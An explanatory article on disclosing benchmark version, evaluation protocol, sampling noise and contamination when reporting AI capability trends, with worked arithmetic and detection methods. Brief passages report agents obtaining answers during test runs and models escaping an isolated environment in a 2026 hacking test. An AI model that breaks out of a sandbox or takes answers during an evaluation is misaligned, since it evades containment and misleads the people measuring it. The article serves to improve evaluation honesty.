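# Disclosing benchmark version and contamination risk when reporting AI capability trends

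## What a claim about capability trends compares

Developers and outside evaluators measure AI models' abilities with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. A capability trend is a claim about how fast ability measured this way changes from one model generation to the next. It can be a line through years of results or two scores side by side in a new model's announcement.

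OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the page announcing the model of that name on September 3, 2026, includes a table of scores for the new model and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The table lists scores on the benchmark ARC-AGI-3 of 99.9% for Astra and 7.8% for Sol. ARC-AGI-3 consists of unfamiliar turn-based puzzle games. A model gets no instructions, has to work out the rules and the goal by playing, and scores higher the fewer actions it needs relative to human players.

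Taken at face value, ability at such games grew by 92 points in one generation. A reader who takes it that way has assumed, probably without noticing, that

- both models played the same games under the same scoring rule;
- both ran in the same software, with the same memory, tools and budget;
- neither had seen more of the games beforehand than the other;
- the scale still had room at the top to register a difference;
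- the gap is larger than chance could produce;
- the games stand for whatever ability the reader has in mind.

The assumption about software is false here, as OpenAI discloses in a footnote. Astra ran in OpenAI's own harness, or scaffold (the program that gives a model tools and runs its steps), with two settings changed "to better match real-world performance." Sol's 7.8% came from the standard harness of the ARC Prize Foundation, which maintains the benchmark.

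In ARC Prize's tests, reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the model's best score is 62.7% with the standard scaffold and 99.9% with one that preserves its hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long histories. The like-for-like comparison is therefore 62.7% against 7.8%, as TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out. That 55-point gain is still very large, but it is 37 points smaller than the one in the table. TNW admits that its own launch coverage printed 99.9% beside 7.8% without mentioning the scaffold.

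Neither number is wrong. Each describes one model in one setup, and the trouble starts when somebody subtracts one from the other.

### The terms

A benchmark score is evidence about an ability. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, objects to reporting the two as synonyms, because people care whether a system can do mathematics, and a mathematics test only helps to estimate that. A claim about a trend can therefore fail if the scores are not comparable with each other, or if they are comparable but measure something narrower than the claimed ability.

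A model generation is one step in a developer's sequence of releases, such as the step from Sol to Astra, or, in charts that pool several developers, one step in the sequence of best available models. Generations can differ in kind. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (Afridi, Ullah and colleagues, 2026) describes GPT-3 as a text predictor and GPT-5 as a system made of a fast model, a slower reasoning model and a router that picks between them, so comparing the two means comparing a model with a product. A single name can also cover more than one version. OpenAI has to specify which Sol its table refers to because the one in ChatGPT's chat mode differs slightly from the one in its developer interface.

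The benchmark version is the exact set of tasks, reference answers and tests on which a model obtained its score. It can change while the benchmark's name stays the same. OpenAI's table gives Astra 61.2 on the Intelligence Index, a composite of several benchmarks by the firm Artificial Analysis, and labels the index v4.1.1. Four weeks later, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) gave the same model 53 on an index of the same name. The firm's results page for a Google model, *Gemini 4 Argon (high)*, labels the index v4.3.2. TNW reported that the firm had rebuilt the index with harder tasks, so the eight-point drop reflects the change in the index, not a loss of ability in Astra.

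The evaluation protocol is everything besides the tasks that affects a score: the prompt, the scaffold, the tools, the number of attempts, the token budget (how much text the model may read and write), the grader that marks the answers, and the statistical analysis. A change in the protocol between points on a trend is called protocol drift. In its system card for GPT-5.6, which describes the model's safety testing, OpenAI warns that graders, datasets and other details of measurement change over time, so scores from outside the card's table are generally not directly comparable with those in it.

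Contamination means that a model has been exposed to the test's own tasks or answers, in training or during the test, and can then score from memory. To reduce the risk, *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a technical report on the earlier benchmarks in the ARC-AGI series, restricts top scores to non-public task sets. In training on the test task, by contrast, a developer trains a model on material that resembles the benchmark but doesn't include its actual items. Training on thousands of similar puzzles doesn't expose the model to the answers, but any gain may not extend far beyond puzzles of that kind.

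A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close to the attainable maximum that it no longer separates them. OpenAI's table shows this clearly for ARC-AGI-1, the oldest benchmark in the series, on which five models from two developers all score either 97.5% or 98.5%. Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 both score 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1, but on ARC-AGI-3 Sol scores 7.8% and Claude Opus 5 scores 30.2%.

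### Five parts of an observed change

With these terms, the change in score between two generations splits into five parts:

observed change = change in ability on unseen tasks under a fixed protocol + change in contamination + change of version + change of protocol + sampling noise

A claim about a capability trend concerns the part of a score difference that comes from a real change in ability. The other parts are the points that each distortion adds or subtracts. Saturation is not a separate part because it affects the first one. Near the top of the scale, a real gain in ability produces few extra points or none.

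Ignoring contamination and noise, the 92.1 points on ARC-AGI-3 split into 54.9 for ability and 37.2 for protocol. That split depends on which protocol is held fixed, because Sol would also have gained from the other scaffold. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the same two features raised Sol's score from 13.3% to 38.3% on the benchmark's public games, which are not the games behind the 7.8%. If they had also added 25 points to the 7.8%, or tripled it, the gain from Sol to Astra inside OpenAI's scaffold would be between 67 and 77 points. This is a rough guess, but it shows that "under a fixed protocol" means little unless the protocol is named. The split is also only an accounting device, since ability and protocol can interact.

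All five parts appear in the Astra announcement's ExploitBench results. ExploitBench tests whether a model can turn known software vulnerabilities into working attacks, and Astra scored 100% on it against Sol's 78.5%. OpenAI acknowledged concerns that exposure to old vulnerabilities had affected such results, so it built a new edition from 20 vulnerabilities from June to August 2026. On that edition, Astra scored 39.0% and Sol 5.5%. A chart that ran from Sol's score on the old edition to Astra's on the new one would appear to show a large drop in ability, even though Astra outscored Sol on both.

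In the footnotes, OpenAI attributes Sol's 5.5% to a limit of 300 turns and says the model reached 11.5% at similar settings when it ran into fewer limits. Some of the 20 vulnerabilities may not permit the required kind of attack, so 100% may be out of reach. Depending on the figures chosen, the gain from one generation to the next is 21.5 points, 33.5 points, or 27.5 points if the turn limit did not also hold Astra back. The 21.5-point gain comes from the edition on which Astra reached the maximum score.

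### Errors of level and errors of slope

Some distortions make every score inaccurate without changing the trend. Suppose three successive models would solve 40%, 50% and 60% of unseen tasks under a fixed protocol, and something then inflates their scores.

| | First model | Second model | Third model | Gain per generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No error | 40 | 50 | 60 | 10 |
| Error of 8 points for every model | 48 | 58 | 68 | 10 |
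| Error of 0, 4 and 8 points | 40 | 54 | 68 | 14 |

An error that is equal for every model shifts all the scores but doesn't change the slope, because it cancels in the subtraction: (50 + 8) − (40 + 8) is still 10. An error that grows from one generation to the next does change the slope, here by 40%. The third model scores 68 in both cases, so a reader can't infer the error in the trend from the size of the error in the newest score.

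OpenAI, for example, reports each model's maximum score "at any effort". It tests the model at several settings for how long it reasons and publishes the best result, which tends to raise every score a little. If the old and new models have the same number of settings, most of this effect raises both scores without changing the gap between them. If the new model has more settings, part of the effect adds to the apparent improvement.

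A constant error cancels out only when growth is measured in points gained. Some measures grow by multiplication instead, such as the time horizons reported by the evaluator METR, which give the length of task a model can complete half the time. If the true values are 10, 20 and 40 minutes, an error that inflates each by a tenth leaves the doubling time unchanged, but one that adds 10 minutes to each makes growth look slower. On a percentage scale, an error that adds 8 points to lower scores cannot add 8 points to a score of 97%, so it distorts the slope of the trend near the ceiling.

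### Sampling noise

Two scores can also differ by chance. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the tasks of a benchmark as a random draw from a larger population of possible tasks. The standard error of a score is its typical distance from the score the model would get on that whole population. For independent tasks that a model either solves or fails, the standard error equals √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share solved and n is the number of tasks. A score of 75% on 500 tasks, the size of the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, has a standard error of √(0.75 × 0.25 / 500), or about 1.9 percentage points.

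The difference between two such scores has a standard error of √(1.9² + 1.9²), or about 2.7 points, because it includes the error in both. At the usual 95% confidence level, an analyst would want a gap of more than 5 points before calling one model better than the other.

If both models took the same 500 tasks, the analyst can compare them task by task. Tasks that are hard for one model tend to be hard for the other, and this shared variation cancels in the difference between their scores. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, measured the effect on more than a hundred thousand pairs of models and found that, as a rule of thumb, the error of a paired difference is about as large as the standard error of one model's score. In the example, that means 1.9 points instead of 2.7. The method requires per-task results on an unchanged set of tasks, so it does not work for a trend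 that switches benchmark versions midway.

Wang also separates two sources of chance variation in a score. A model may answer the same question differently on a second try, and a different but equally good set of questions would have produced a different score. Averaging over repeated runs reduces only the first, and error bars based on reruns alone leave out the second.

The formula often underestimates the standard error. Many benchmarks have groups of related questions, and Miller found that accounting for them tripled the standard error on DROP, a reading test. When a language model grades the answers, the choice of grader and the wording of its instructions add variation. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) reports conventional standard errors 53 to 70% smaller than the corrected ones in two applications. Underestimated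 errors matter most when the gaps between scores are small. In *evalci*, Chandrahas (2026) reanalyzed a ranking of nine models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, and found that three of the eight gaps between neighbors were not statistically significant. For Astra's score of 39.0% on the 20 tasks of the new ExploitBench, the formula gives a standard error of up to 11 points.

Companies use the word "noise" more loosely. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, found that several figures on the Astra page had changed within hours of its publication. The score of Anthropic's Fable 5.1 on a mathematics benchmark went from 87.8% to 78% and then to 83%. A spokesperson answered that most evaluations have noise of a few percentage points, depending on the checkpoint, the scaffold and the run. Only the variation between runs comes from sampling. A different checkpoint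 (a saved state from training) is strictly speaking a different model, and the scaffold is part of the protocol.

Sampling noise shrinks with more data. If each generation's score has an independent error of 1.9 points, the slope of a line through five evenly spaced generations has a standard error of about 0.6 points per generation, compared with 2.7 for a line through two generations. Adding more models and tasks does not reduce the error from contamination that grows with every release, or from scaffolds that improve alongside the models.

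### Who relies on these trends

Developers use such comparisons in their safety frameworks, the policies that tie precautions to what a model can do. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 begins its assessment under the company's Responsible Scaling Policy by finding that the model is not more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had already judged to pose very low alignment risk. This judgment depends on the difference between two models, so an error common to both has little effect on it. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets thresholds, and the company concluded that Astra meets the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Such a conclusion depends on the model's absolute level of capability, so an inflated or depressed score can put the model on the wrong side of a threshold regardless of the trend.

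Forecasters depend on the slope. Messing writes that evaluations drive projections of AI's effect on the labor market, as well as deployment decisions and safety standards. Governments also depend on the slope when they plan ahead. Kearns warns that misplaced estimates of capability can obscure AI's effect on employment and so hinder the policy response. An error in the slope adds more error to the forecast with each generation extrapolated. In the table above, the excess of 4 points per generation has already added 8 points to the third model's score, and extrapolating to the sixth model adds another 12.

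## How contamination is detected and what each test can show

Contamination distorts a trend when some model generations were trained on more of the test than others, so readers need to know which models were exposed to which tasks. The training data would show this, but developers rarely publish it. Outsiders have to infer exposure from a model's behavior, and each test they use covers only part of the question of whether a model is contaminated.

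### How test material reaches a model

Benchmark items can enter a model's training data at both main stages of training. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection, much of it from web crawls. A crawler may pick up the benchmark's own files, a copy in a public code repository, or a forum thread that quotes its items. In post-training, the developer tunes the resulting base model on chosen examples and rewards it for good answers. Those examples may include exercises that somebody adapted from the test. *BAITBENCH* (2026) lists datasets derived from benchmarks as a route that may not leave an exact match in the training data.

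Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, sort the routes by "defeated mitigation", meaning the countermeasure that each route gets past.

| Type | What reaches the model | What closes the route |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | The test item, in any wording or language | Keeping items private, or removing them from training data |
| Derivative | The documents from which somebody wrote the item | Control over sources, or items that need several sources combined |
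| Temporal | The outcome that settles the item | Items still unresolved when training data collection ended |
| Distributional | Many other items with the same pattern | Altering or regenerating tasks without changing what they test |
| Acquired | The answer, found during the test run | Removing answers from the test environment, cutting network access, reading transcripts |

A private test set keeps the questions out of a model's training data, but the model may still have trained on sources that contain the answers. If a hospital writes secret questions from published case reports, a model trained on those reports can answer from memory. Similarly, a question that asks a model to predict which gene causes a disease no longer tests prediction once the model has trained on news of the discovery.

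Paraphrases and translations count as direct contamination, because keeping the items private would have prevented them. They are hard to filter out. Angulo and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment in which text filters missed rephrased test items, and training on them raised a 13-billion-parameter model to GPT-4's level.

Unlike the other types, acquired contamination is specific to one run of one model. A coding agent may find the official fix in the version history of the software it is repairing, or find the benchmark's answers through a web search. In July 2026, models in a test of hacking ability broke out of their isolated environment, though accounts differ on whether the breach got them any answers. A benchmark's maintainers can't rule out acquired contamination in advance for runs that other people conduct.

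### Training on the test task

Distributional contamination overlaps with training on the test task. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) gives an example from school mathematics, in which a model that has seen three problems of one kind may have to reason through the fourth, but a model that has seen 10,000 can complete the next one by following the pattern.

Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, compared 56 base models from before and after November 2023. At equal pretraining compute, the newer models led by 7 points on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, and by 19 points on GSM8K, a set of grade-school arithmetic problems. When the researchers trained every model on the same task-related data before testing it, no significant lead remained.

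The researchers doubt that memorized questions explain newer models' lead on MMLU. On two other benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag, newer models led only after the researchers put the questions into MMLU's multiple-choice format, so the newer models had apparently become better at the format.

Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, found a similar effect in reasoning models. Variants fine-tuned from Qwen2.5-Math-7B outscored that base model by about 27 points on average, but the lead nearly disappeared after a short round of training familiarized all the models, including the base, with the test. Variants trained on a stronger model's answers (DeepSeek-R1-Distill) kept an advantage, so familiarity doesn't explain every gain.

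Developers can address leaked items by removing them, but this does nothing about familiarity with the task. They therefore can't work out what to fix from a test that doesn't distinguish leakage from familiarity.

### Searching the training data

A text-overlap search cuts the training data and the test items into short runs of text and returns the items that share a run with the training data. According to tianpan.co's *The benchmark leak* (2026), OpenAI counted a shared run of 13 words as contamination for GPT-3 and one of 50 characters for GPT-4.

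Newer searches also look for looser matches. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compared its 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items from 12 groups of benchmarks, looking for exact matches, near-duplicates and similar meaning. The search covered only those training tasks, so it couldn't have found a test item that the model saw earlier in training. It also left out the reference answers, so it would have missed any that leaked without their questions.

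Only the developer can search the training data for benchmark questions, unless that data is public. A search that finds no matches doesn't rule out paraphrases, translations, source documents or matches in data that nobody searched. Outsiders otherwise have to run text matching without the training data. Reddy (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, flagged 13.8% of 513 MMLU questions with a text-matching procedure, and 66.7% of those in philosophy. Reddy used only public interfaces and open benchmarks, so these figures can't be a count of questions in any model's training data. The sample also averages nine questions per subject, so the philosophy figure would represent about six questions.

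A canary string is a unique random string that a benchmark's makers put in every file so that developers can easily find and drop any document containing it from their training data. Outsiders can check whether a finished model has memorized the string by getting the model to reproduce it or, as tianpan.co describes, by comparing the probability the model assigns to it with the probabilities of random strings of the same length. The second method requires access to the model's probabilities.

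*Reasons to care about Canary Strings* reports that GPT-4, several Claude models and Gemini 3 Pro can reproduce the canary of BIG-bench, a large older benchmark. This doesn't necessarily mean they saw any test items, because other benchmarks built their own canaries around the BIG-bench string and blog posts quote it. Google has confirmed that it doesn't filter on canaries. In a comment on the same piece, someone with direct knowledge of Gemini explains that the company's filter looks for the benchmark questions themselves. A model that can't reproduce the canary may still have trained on the questions, since someone could have copied them without it.

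### Comparing older tasks with newer ones

Anyone with dated tasks and a model's training cutoff, the date at which its training data ends, can compare the model's scores on tasks from before and after the cutoff. In one such comparison, Astra scored 61 points lower on the new edition of ExploitBench than on the old one. The drop is weak evidence of how much exposure to the older tasks contributed, because the newer vulnerabilities may also be harder.

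A model's training cutoff may be unknown. *Uncovering the Tells* (Lau, Pawlicki and colleagues, 2026) used texts from 2026 as a supposedly unseen comparison for recent models, but couldn't rule out that Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro had trained on some of them, because the developers hadn't published the cutoffs. Equal scores on old and new tasks don't rule out contamination either, since the newer tasks may be easier or follow a pattern the model was trained on.

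A replica avoids some of these problems by imitating the old benchmark. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, built the best-known one, GSM1k, to replicate GSM8K. Human annotators at Scale AI looked at three GSM8K problems and wrote new ones with a set number of solution steps, without help from a language model. Other annotators then solved the 2,108 drafts without seeing the answers. 1,419 drafts passed this check, and 1,375 of those passed a quality audit. The team kept 1,205, chosen so that their answers were about as large as GSM8K's.

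The team then tested how closely GSM1k matched GSM8K. Annotators asked to pick the one GSM1k problem out of five succeeded 21.83% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Other annotators solved an average of 4.07 GSM8K problems and 4.36 GSM1k problems in 15 minutes, so GSM1k was about as hard as GSM8K or slightly easier. Two models trained on data from before GSM8K's publication scored about the same on both benchmarks.

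The largest drops in score from GSM8K to GSM1k were about 8 points. Phi and Mistral models scored lower on GSM1k at nearly every size, while frontier models' scores dropped little or not at all. Models with large drops could still solve new problems. Phi-2, for example, lost 6 points but solved more than half of GSM1k.

Sampling noise alone can produce a small drop. For a model that scores around 85% on both sets, the difference has a 95% margin of error of about 2.8 points. *Residual Context Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports drops of 2 to 7 points for the SDAR-Chat family of models and takes them as a sign of contamination. For a single model, a drop at the low end of that range could be chance, but a consistent drop across a family is stronger evidence.

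Zhang and colleagues also checked whether models with larger drops assigned higher probability to GSM8K's text, as would be expected if they had memorized it. The rank correlation was 0.36, although the abstract labels the same number r², which would mean a correlation of 0.6. But one of the models with the largest drops assigned the test a fairly low probability. The researchers suspect that its reward training exposed it to the solutions' reasoning but not to the problems. The Llemma models were another exception, since their drop was minimal even though their training data contained a few GSM8K examples.

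A replica can miss contamination altogether. The researchers suggest that frontier models may have seen GSM8K and still show no gap, because they can also solve new problems of that difficulty. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a gap, and it seems unlikely that the company cleaned the data for that model alone.

Later papers have mostly limited what can be concluded from the gap. *Benchmark Inflation* (2024) examined the 50 GSM1k problems that were public at the time and found a small but statistically significant difference between them and GSM8K. *Excess Separability* (2026) points out that memorization, an imperfect match between the two benchmarks, or training that overfits GSM8K's style could each explain a gap, and that scores alone can't distinguish among them. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) adds that nobody can guarantee GSM1k was unseen by every model. GSM1k remains good evidence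 that some model families' GSM8K scores overstated their ability at new problems, but it's weaker evidence about why.

### Altering the tasks

A tester can change existing tasks, rather than write new ones, and see whether the score falls. Anyone can do this with a public benchmark. The changes range from new wording or numbers to a different requirement.

Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) repeated a test of this kind, MaxxBench, in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*. MaxxBench changes the requirements or starting code of 89 tasks from the coding benchmark DeepSWE. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's score fell from 75.8% to 62.5%, and Kimi K3.1 Pro's fell from 83.8% to 68.0%. These drops are large, but a changed requirement can also make a task harder. A drop would also look the same whether the model had memorized the tasks or had trained heavily on similar ones.

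Smaller changes to the problems often give less clear results. *Mathematical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) changed the numbers in GSM8K problems and found a gap of 6 points for Gemma 2 2B and about 1 point for GPT-4o. Two other models had a gap of −2 points, meaning they did slightly better on the altered problems. *MathConstruct* (2025) tested reworded problems and found a gap of 4.0 ± 3.6 points for o1-mini. This gap was statistically significant on its own, but not after correcting for the 12 models tested.

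A tester who tries enough models and alterations will find a gap between scores on the original and altered questions. Angulo and colleagues therefore ask testers to fix the set of alterations before scoring and to report the gap with an uncertainty interval. If the score doesn't drop on the altered questions, the model can handle changes of that kind, but it may still have seen the originals in training.

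### Statistical detectors

Some methods look for traces of training in the probabilities a model assigns to text. Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026), in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, tested three of them on 25 models:

- LLM Dataset Inference checks whether a benchmark looks more familiar to the model than a comparison set it has never seen.
- Post-Hoc Dataset Inference does much the same, but has another model write the comparison set.
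- CoDeC places other items from the same dataset before each item. These examples usually improve predictions on unfamiliar text, but help little or even hurt on memorized text.

Only 201 of 335 verdicts were correct. The first method raised false alarms when the comparison set differed in style from the benchmark, and the second needed more text than a benchmark contains. CoDeC often couldn't tell the part of a dataset used in training from the part held back. The researchers conclude that such tests can't yet replace a record of what went into training.

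Most commercial providers don't give outsiders the probabilities their models assign to text. Lau and colleagues built a detector that needs only the model's output. It separated seen from unseen datasets almost perfectly on 11 open base models, but worked much less well on five models reached through public interfaces. Two of the five were Claude models, whose results were unreliable because they mostly replied as an assistant instead of continuing the text. For all five, the detector found no more sign of prior exposure to MMLU than to texts from 2026.

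Later training can also hide traces of contamination. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) tested ten detectors and reports that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, conceals earlier contamination from them. A negative result is therefore weak evidence that a model is uncontaminated, especially if the model went through long post-training.

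### Prompting for recall

The most convincing evidence of contamination is a model reproducing benchmark text from memory. The tester gives the model part of the benchmark and checks whether it produces more of the text. Anyone with access to the model can try this, as OpenAI did with SWE-bench Verified. However, a chat model may not continue text as a base model would.

A recall test depends heavily on exact wording. *Structural Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports a contamination score of 78.1% on GSM8K for Falcon3-3B-Instruct, against 1.3% for an older comparison model. On a minimally reworded version, every model scored 0.0%. This supports the view that the models had memorized the original text, but it also means the test could miss contamination in a model trained only on a paraphrase.

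Qin and colleagues avoided a common objection to recall tests, that the prompt already contains part of the answer. For each of 20 benchmarks, they gave four public base models a few solved examples and one question, and switched off the signals that normally stop a model after its answer. The models kept writing until they reached a length limit. Software then compared this extra text with the rest of the test set, excluding everything in the prompt.

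An item counted as leaked only if the model wrote out the complete question, any answer options or accompanying passage, and the reference answer together. Capitalization and spacing could differ, but paraphrases and equivalent answers didn't count. For HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, the model had to reproduce the benchmark's own solution in full. For GSM8K, the question and final number were enough.

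The next table gives the share of items leaked on four of the benchmarks. It also gives each model's average score over all 20 benchmarks, before and after the researchers marked every leaked item wrong. OpenBookQA has elementary science questions, and GPQA-Main has graduate-level ones.

| Base model | HumanEval | OpenBookQA | GSM8K | GPQA-Main | Average score | Average with leaked items marked wrong |
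|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 96.3% | 85.4% | 80.1% | 34.6% | 85.17 | 68.55 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 73.8% | 0.0% | 4.4% | 0.0% | 80.01 | 75.03 |
| Hy3-preview | 6.7% | 0.0% | 5.1% | 0.0% | 79.86 | 78.55 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.1% | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.0% | 77.95 | 76.48 |

After answering one HumanEval problem, ERNIE wrote out the next four in their original order, including the misspelling "examble". This is hard to explain without exposure to the test set.

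A match does not always prove leakage. On WinoGrande, each of the four models reproduced 12.6% to 14.4% of the items, but the benchmark consists of paired sentences that differ in one word, so a model that sees one sentence can guess the other. The researchers warn against reading these matches as leakage, yet they still count the matched items as wrong in their adjusted averages, which accounts for about a third of DeepSeek's 1.5-point loss.

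The strict rule also misses probable leaks. HumanEval+ has nearly the same questions as HumanEval but more demanding checks, and ERNIE reproduced 98.8% of its questions. Only 6.1% counted as leaked, because the model's solutions rarely matched the dataset's reference solutions. The researchers note that even a benchmark with no matches may have been in the training data.

### What a contamination-adjusted score measures

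Qin and colleagues' "Anti-Hack" score is a model's average with leaked items marked wrong. It ranks ERNIE last of the four models instead of first. The score is conservative because a model would rarely have failed every item it recited.

ERNIE's adjusted HumanEval score mostly measures how much of the test leaked. It falls from 100% to 3.66% because 158 of the 164 problems counted as leaked, and the adjustment gives no credit for those. ERNIE solved all six remaining problems, and six out of 164 is 3.66%.

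Another way to estimate the effect of leakage from the study's figures is to exclude the leaked items. On GPQA-Main, ERNIE solved about 76% of the items it had recited and 50% of the others. The other three base models scored between 48% and 51% on the whole benchmark. This suggests that leakage added about 9 points to ERNIE's overall score of 59%, whereas marking leaked items wrong lowers it by 26 points.

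The same calculation across all 20 benchmarks gives ERNIE an average of roughly 84, which would keep it in first place. That figure is probably too high, since the remaining items include leaks that the strict rule missed. The remaining items may also differ in difficulty from those removed. ERNIE's ability on unseen tasks could plausibly lie anywhere between 68.55 and roughly 84, and undetected leaks could put it lower still. If reproducing the question alone counts as a leak, the average with leaked items marked wrong drops to 60.93.

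Other adjustments depend on their own assumptions. *DCR* (2025) gives Qwen2.5-7B a contamination factor of 36.1% on GSM8K and an adjusted accuracy of 38.0%, which is reliable only if the factor is. A trend also requires the same probe and settings for every model. Otherwise, a model that recites less readily than its predecessor will seem to have improved.

### What the evidence allows a report to say

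The wording of a claim should match the test behind it.

| Evidence | Wording it permits | Wording that goes too far |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap search finds nothing | "No verbatim overlap found in the post-training data, at a threshold of 13 words" | "Uncontaminated" |
| Model reproduces the canary | "The model trained on text containing the canary" | "The model trained on the test" |
| Lower score on tasks from after the cutoff | "The score is 12 points lower on newer tasks, which may differ in difficulty" | "Contamination added 12 points" |
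| No gap between benchmark and replica | "No gap larger than the 3-point margin of error" | "The model never saw the benchmark" |
| Score falls on altered tasks | "The score depends partly on the original form of the tasks" | "The model memorized the answers" |
| Statistical detector gives a positive result | "The signal is consistent with exposure" | "The model trained on this benchmark" |
| Model recites items absent from the prompt | "The model reproduced 158 of 164 items with their solutions" | "The model can't solve these items" |

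Angulo and colleagues allow "unknown" as an entry in their proposed disclosure form, but ask for the reason: nobody outside could check, nobody did check, or the developer knows and won't say. Evaluators without access to the training data often can't rule out direct, derivative or temporal contamination. But they can alter the tasks and read the transcripts of the test runs, so "unknown" for distributional or acquired contamination usually means that nobody checked.

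## How contamination changes the slope of a trend

Evidence that a model has seen part of a benchmark doesn't show how many points the exposure was worth, or how far it moved the trend. To work that out, an analyst has to know the exposure of both the older and the newer model, and how exposure turns into points. The simplest account treats a score as a mixture of tasks the model recalls and tasks it doesn't:

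S = (1 − k)a + kr

The model's score is S = (1 − k)a + kr, where k is the share of tasks it recalls, r is its success rate on those tasks, and a is its success rate on unseen tasks. If the recalled tasks are of average difficulty, the model would have solved them at rate a without recall, so recall adds k(r − a) to the score.

A model can recite a benchmark item and still answer it incorrectly. ERNIE-5.5-Flash failed about a quarter of the GPQA-Main items it had recited, so recall added only about 9 points to its score. If it had answered all of them correctly (r = 1), recall would have added 17. The examples below use r = 1 to keep the arithmetic short, so they show the largest gain that a given amount of recall can produce.

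### One real gain, four reported gains

Suppose a model solves 60% of unseen tasks and its successor solves 66%. The real gain is 6 points, but the reported gain depends on how much of the benchmark each model has memorized.

| Recall | k, older model | k, newer model | Older score | Newer score | Reported gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 60.0 | 66.0 | 6.0 |
| Rising | 5% | 20% | 62.0 | 72.8 | 10.8 |
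| Constant | 20% | 20% | 68.0 | 72.8 | 4.8 |
| Falling | 20% | 5% | 68.0 | 67.7 | −0.3 |

Contamination can therefore steepen a trend, flatten it or hide it altogether. With r = 1, and with subscripts 1 and 2 for the older and newer model, the reported gain is

S₂ − S₁ = (1 − k₂)(a₂ − a₁) + (k₂ − k₁)(1 − a₁)

The first term is the real gain, reduced because it can only appear on tasks that the newer model doesn't recall. The second is the effect of the change in recall, which is larger when the older model was weak. When recall rises from 5% to 20%, the terms are 4.8 and 6.0 points, so more than half of the reported gain comes from recall. A small rise in recall is enough to steepen the trend. In this example, the reduction in the real gain and the effect of recall cancel if k rises from 5% to about 5.9%, and any larger rise exaggerates the gain.

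When k is constant, recall flattens the trend because it adds fewer points to a better model's score. At k = 20%, it adds 8.0 points to the older model's score and 6.8 to the newer one's. An analyst can avoid this problem by dividing one model's failure rate by the other's. Recall multiplies both rates by (1 − k), so that factor cancels. The failure rate falls by 15% in either case, from 40% to 34% without recall and from 32% to 27.2% with it.

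Recall of benchmark items is likely to fall after a developer starts to filter its training data properly. The newer model then scores slightly worse than its predecessor even though it is better, and the developer's chart shows a decline caused by the filtering.

Usually nobody outside the developer knows k. Suppose an analyst sees scores of 62.0 and 72.8 for two models and believes that each recalls between 0% and 20% of the tasks. The real gain could then be anywhere from 4.0 to 20.3 points. If the analyst also knows that both models recall the same unknown share, the range narrows to between 10.8 and 13.5 points. Knowing whether exposure changed is therefore more useful for estimating a trend than knowing roughly how high it is.

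### A model that recalled more than its predecessor

The clearest recent case of rising recall is between two models from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, Kimi K3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro. The company's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* announces "major advances in coding" over earlier models. K3.1 Pro is a further-trained version of Kimi K3, which came out in July 2026 (Franzen, 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*). Because the two models share their original pretraining, any new exposure to a benchmark probably came from the later training.

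In *Kimi K3.1 Pro Recalls and Enforces Hidden Test Rules*, a technical report, Schaeffer and Räuker (2026) examined both models on Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that agents carry out through the command line. Hidden tests check the agent's work, and some of them enforce rules that the task description doesn't mention. According to *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, they found that K3.1 Pro stated such rules as if they were part of its instructions in 23.3% of its attempts, while K3 never did. When they edited a task to contradict a hidden rule, K3.1 Pro kept following the hidden rule.

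Qin and colleagues repeated the experiment on version 4.0 of the benchmark, with one attempt per task and a language model as judge. They used two setups:

- While solving 63 tasks normally, K3.1 Pro stated a hidden rule on 9 of them (14.3%) and K3 on 1 (1.6%). A difference that large would arise by chance less than 2% of the time.
- When the researchers started the model's reasoning for it, so that it went on to list its instructions, K3.1 Pro included hidden rules on 34 of 66 tasks (51.5%) and K3 on 6 (9.1%).

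The replication supports the contrast between the models, although K3's rate is no longer zero. The results from normal solving matter more for the trend because models are scored under those conditions. A model asked to list instructions may also invent plausible ones, and some of these will match a hidden test by luck.

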